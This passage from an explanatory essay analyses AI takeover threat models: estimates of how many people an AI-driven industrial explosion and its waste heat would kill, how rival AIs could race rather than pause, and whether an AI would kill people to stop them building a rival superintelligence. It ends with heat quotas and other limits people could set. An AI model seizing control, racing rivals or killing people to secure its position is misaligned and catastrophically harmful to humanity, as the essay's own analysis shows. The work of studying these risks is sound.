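The AI might not want fast growth, which raises the chance that Earth stays livable to about 75%. Industrial expansion therefore has about a 25% chance of killing a large share of people, including a 15% chance of killing everyone.

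A small motivation might fail for three reasons. First, an impatient AI could lose a lot from even a short delay. If it valued each year's results 5% less than those of the year before, a month's delay would reduce the value of its results by about 0.4%, which is 4 million times a billionth. Greenblatt notes that such an AI would have less reason to take over and more reason to make deals with people. Second, competition between AIs might rule out a delay. Third, an AI might make a mistake or never get round to such a minor goal, as large organisations often do.

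Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself would also kill about a quarter of people on average, and he gives an 8% chance that an AI would actively want many people dead. Altogether, he estimates that about half of all people would die, with a 25% chance of extinction. In later comments he was more pessimistic about industry, giving a 35% chance that it would kill more than half of all people and a 25% chance of something close to extinction.

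Greenblatt's result depends heavily on the 85% figure. He later estimated about a 35% chance that an AI cares enough for its own reasons and about a 75% chance that trade would give it enough reason. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, close to his original figure. But he accepts that they are correlated, and the trade estimate depends on the AI being interested in such deals and on nobody offering more for a different outcome. One reader put the chance of any motivation at no more than 10 to 15%, which, with Greenblatt's other assumptions, would make the chance of mass death from industry close to 90%.

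### Rivals who cannot afford to wait

Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after a takeover, the most likely reason is conflict between powerful AIs. A society as a whole gains almost nothing by growing a few days faster, but one member that grows faster than the others can gain a great deal at their expense.

Suppose that two powers own equal amounts of industry and that one of them pauses for a time t while the other keeps doubling every D. The share left to the one that paused is

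share = 1/(1 + 2^(t/D))

| Doubling time | Share after a one-month pause | Share after a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 49.3% | 41% |
| One year | 48.6% | 33% |
| One month | 33% | 0.02% |
| One week | 5% | Almost nothing |

If industry doubles every year, a power that pauses for a month loses less than 3% of its half share. Even a slight concern for people might be enough for an AI to accept that loss if other AIs cared too. If industry doubles every week, the same pause loses the power nine-tenths of its half and could lose it a war. Faster growth therefore makes restraint a smaller sacrifice for a single AI but a larger one for rivals.

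Restraint by one power would not keep Earth livable if another kept growing. Suppose two powers each use half a petawatt and one stops growing. The other could continue until the total reached about 12 petawatts, when a runaway greenhouse effect might begin to threaten its machines. The power that stopped would then account for about 4% of the total, and most inhabited regions would already be deadly.

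If both powers paused together, each would still own half, so they would lose very little by agreeing. But each would have to trust or monitor the other. Soares does not expect long fights over resources because he thinks one AI would probably gain a decisive lead over the rest. In that case, whether Earth stayed livable would depend less on rivalry and more on the winner's preferences.

### Whether people would fight back

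The estimates of deaths from industry mostly treat people as bystanders. One critic of Greenblatt's figures objected in 2026 that people who saw the oceans heating up would resist, and that either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. The critic therefore expects that either few people or nearly everyone would die.

The critic gave superintelligence a 63% chance of killing less than 1% of people, a 29% chance of killing everyone or leaving only a few captives, and an 8% chance of something in between. These figures include the possibility that no takeover happens. If a takeover does happen, the critic expects about 89% of people to die, while Greenblatt expects about half to die.

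People would probably resist a sudden takeover that left them with armies, factories and time to use both. Soares adds that an AI would have a reason to kill people even if they were losing, because they might build a second superintelligence to oppose it. A reader of his essay replied that assigning several AI guards to every person would use almost none of the AI's resources. A very powerful AI could therefore leave people alive under guard, but this might be too risky for a weaker one.

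The objection is much less convincing if people lose influence gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. Governments that no longer needed human workers, taxpayers or soldiers would have less reason to listen to them, and there might be no single event to resist. The warming would also come late, because the oceans would absorb most of the heat at first. By then, machines might grow most of the food and run the hospitals and power grids, so attacking the machines would also harm the people who depended on them.

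Mass death from habitat degradation alone is therefore unlikely soon after a sudden takeover but plausible at the end of a slow loss of control. If people fought over the climate and lost, weapons would kill many of them before the heat did. Habitat degradation would then have led to interference competition, in which competitors harm or obstruct each other directly.

### Limits that people could set

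If people keep control, they could cap added heat and divide the cap into quotas, as Shulman suggested, rather than depend on an AI's goodwill. Holding the eventual warming from waste heat to 1 kelvin would allow about 600 terawatts of new heat. Divided equally, that is about 73 kilowatts per person, 30 times the current average energy use. The United States, with about 4% of the world's people, would get about 25 terawatts, roughly eight times its current energy use.

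A heat limit is easier to accept than a carbon limit because no country would have to cut anything at first. It would also be fairly easy to check. Producing one terawatt of nuclear heat takes about 440 reactors, and satellites can detect the warm water and air that large power stations release. Industry on that scale would be much harder to hide than a new AI model.

The quotas would have to count heat instead of electricity, because nuclear plants add much more heat than solar panels for the same output. A heat limit alone would encourage companies to build solar farms, some of them on farmland, while a law that protected only farmland would encourage nuclear power. Governments would need both limits to control both problems.

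Pollution limits are cheaper, but they have to cover temporary equipment. Cleaning the exhaust from the gas turbines near Memphis would not repay its cost within a year, and Mississippi had little reason to require it to protect Tennessee. Industry that doubled every year would use a lot of temporary equipment. National standards would work better than state ones because they could account for everyone downwind.

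People in control might still choose more growth. Most of the early danger from heat would fall on places that are already hot and humid, such as South Asia, while much of the profit might go to owners in cooler countries. Each doubling of industry would also give those owners more money to spend on lobbying. A limit would be easier to pass now, while it affects only future profits, than after companies have built the factories it would close.

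### Climate policy as a precedent

Climate policy shows that governments can curb a shared danger, but it has worked slowly. Nearly every country joined a climate treaty in the 1990s, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about two-thirds between 1990 and 2024. Policy and cheaper clean energy have still improved the outlook. In 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme expected current policies to lead to 2.8 °C of warming this century, compared with 3 to 3.5 °C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015.

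An industrial explosion would leave much less time. The Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for rich countries, came into force just over seven years after countries adopted it. If energy use had doubled every year during that time, it would have grown about 150-fold, to 3 petawatts. The waste heat, together with today's greenhouse gases, would eventually cause more than 6 kelvin of warming. The Paris Agreement came into force in under a year, but it lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it.

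Yudkowsky and Soares mention a more encouraging case, the repair of the ozone layer. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in fridges and spray cans could destroy ozone. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after researchers reported the hole over Antarctica. They have since phased out about 99% of the gases it controls. The treaty restricted trade with countries that had not joined, and every country eventually joined.

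Waste heat resembles ozone loss in that a few very large companies might be responsible for most of it, because they would own most of the machines. But the chemical companies could sell substitutes for the gases that harmed the ozone layer, and an economy that keeps growing on Earth has no substitute for releasing heat. The closest equivalent is moving industry to space, which would take time. Trade restrictions might also fail against an economy that mined its own metals and built its own robots, because it would not need to sell anything abroad.

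The precedent supports setting limits before the growth starts. Governments have kept environmental agreements for decades, but they have never negotiated one while the problem doubled every year. A state that expected its rival to cheat would face the same calculation as the two AI powers above. Pausing for a year while the rival kept growing could cut its share of their combined industry from half to a third, so reliable monitoring would matter more than ambitious targets.

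### Proposals in 2026

The best-known proposals of 2026 concern AI systems, not the amount of industry they might run. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) discusses two of them. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for companies to pace their development of the most advanced models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development.

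A pause would delay an industrial explosion, and a lasting ban on superintelligence might prevent the fastest kinds. Neither would limit heat or land use if companies automated industry with AI that was still legal. Robots that could do most factory work might be enough for rapid growth, even without any system that outperformed people at everything.

Hattiangadi and colleagues think that warnings of an imminent AI takeover are unfounded and that companies' reckless expansion is the greater threat. That expansion now harms people mainly through air pollution and carbon emissions, because its waste heat is still trivial. But the same companies could later decide how fast automated industry grows, so regulating their power plants now would be useful practice for setting stricter limits later.

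Rules that affect the physical scale of industry are still local or narrow. PJM's proposal to cut power to some large new customers would protect the grid during heatwaves and cold snaps, but it would not limit growth by customers who bring their own power stations. Air pollution permits limit the emissions from each chimney but not the number of chimneys in a country. No prominent proposal from 2026 seems to cap the total energy use or heat output of automated industry.

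Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people cannot always leave such decisions to future AI systems, because important choices would come in quick succession and be hard to reverse. It lists a race to claim resources in space as one problem to prepare for. A heat limit on Earth could start that race sooner, so governments would also need rules for dividing those resources. They could agree on a provisional heat limit first, since energy use would have to double about five times before the limit stopped anyone from building.
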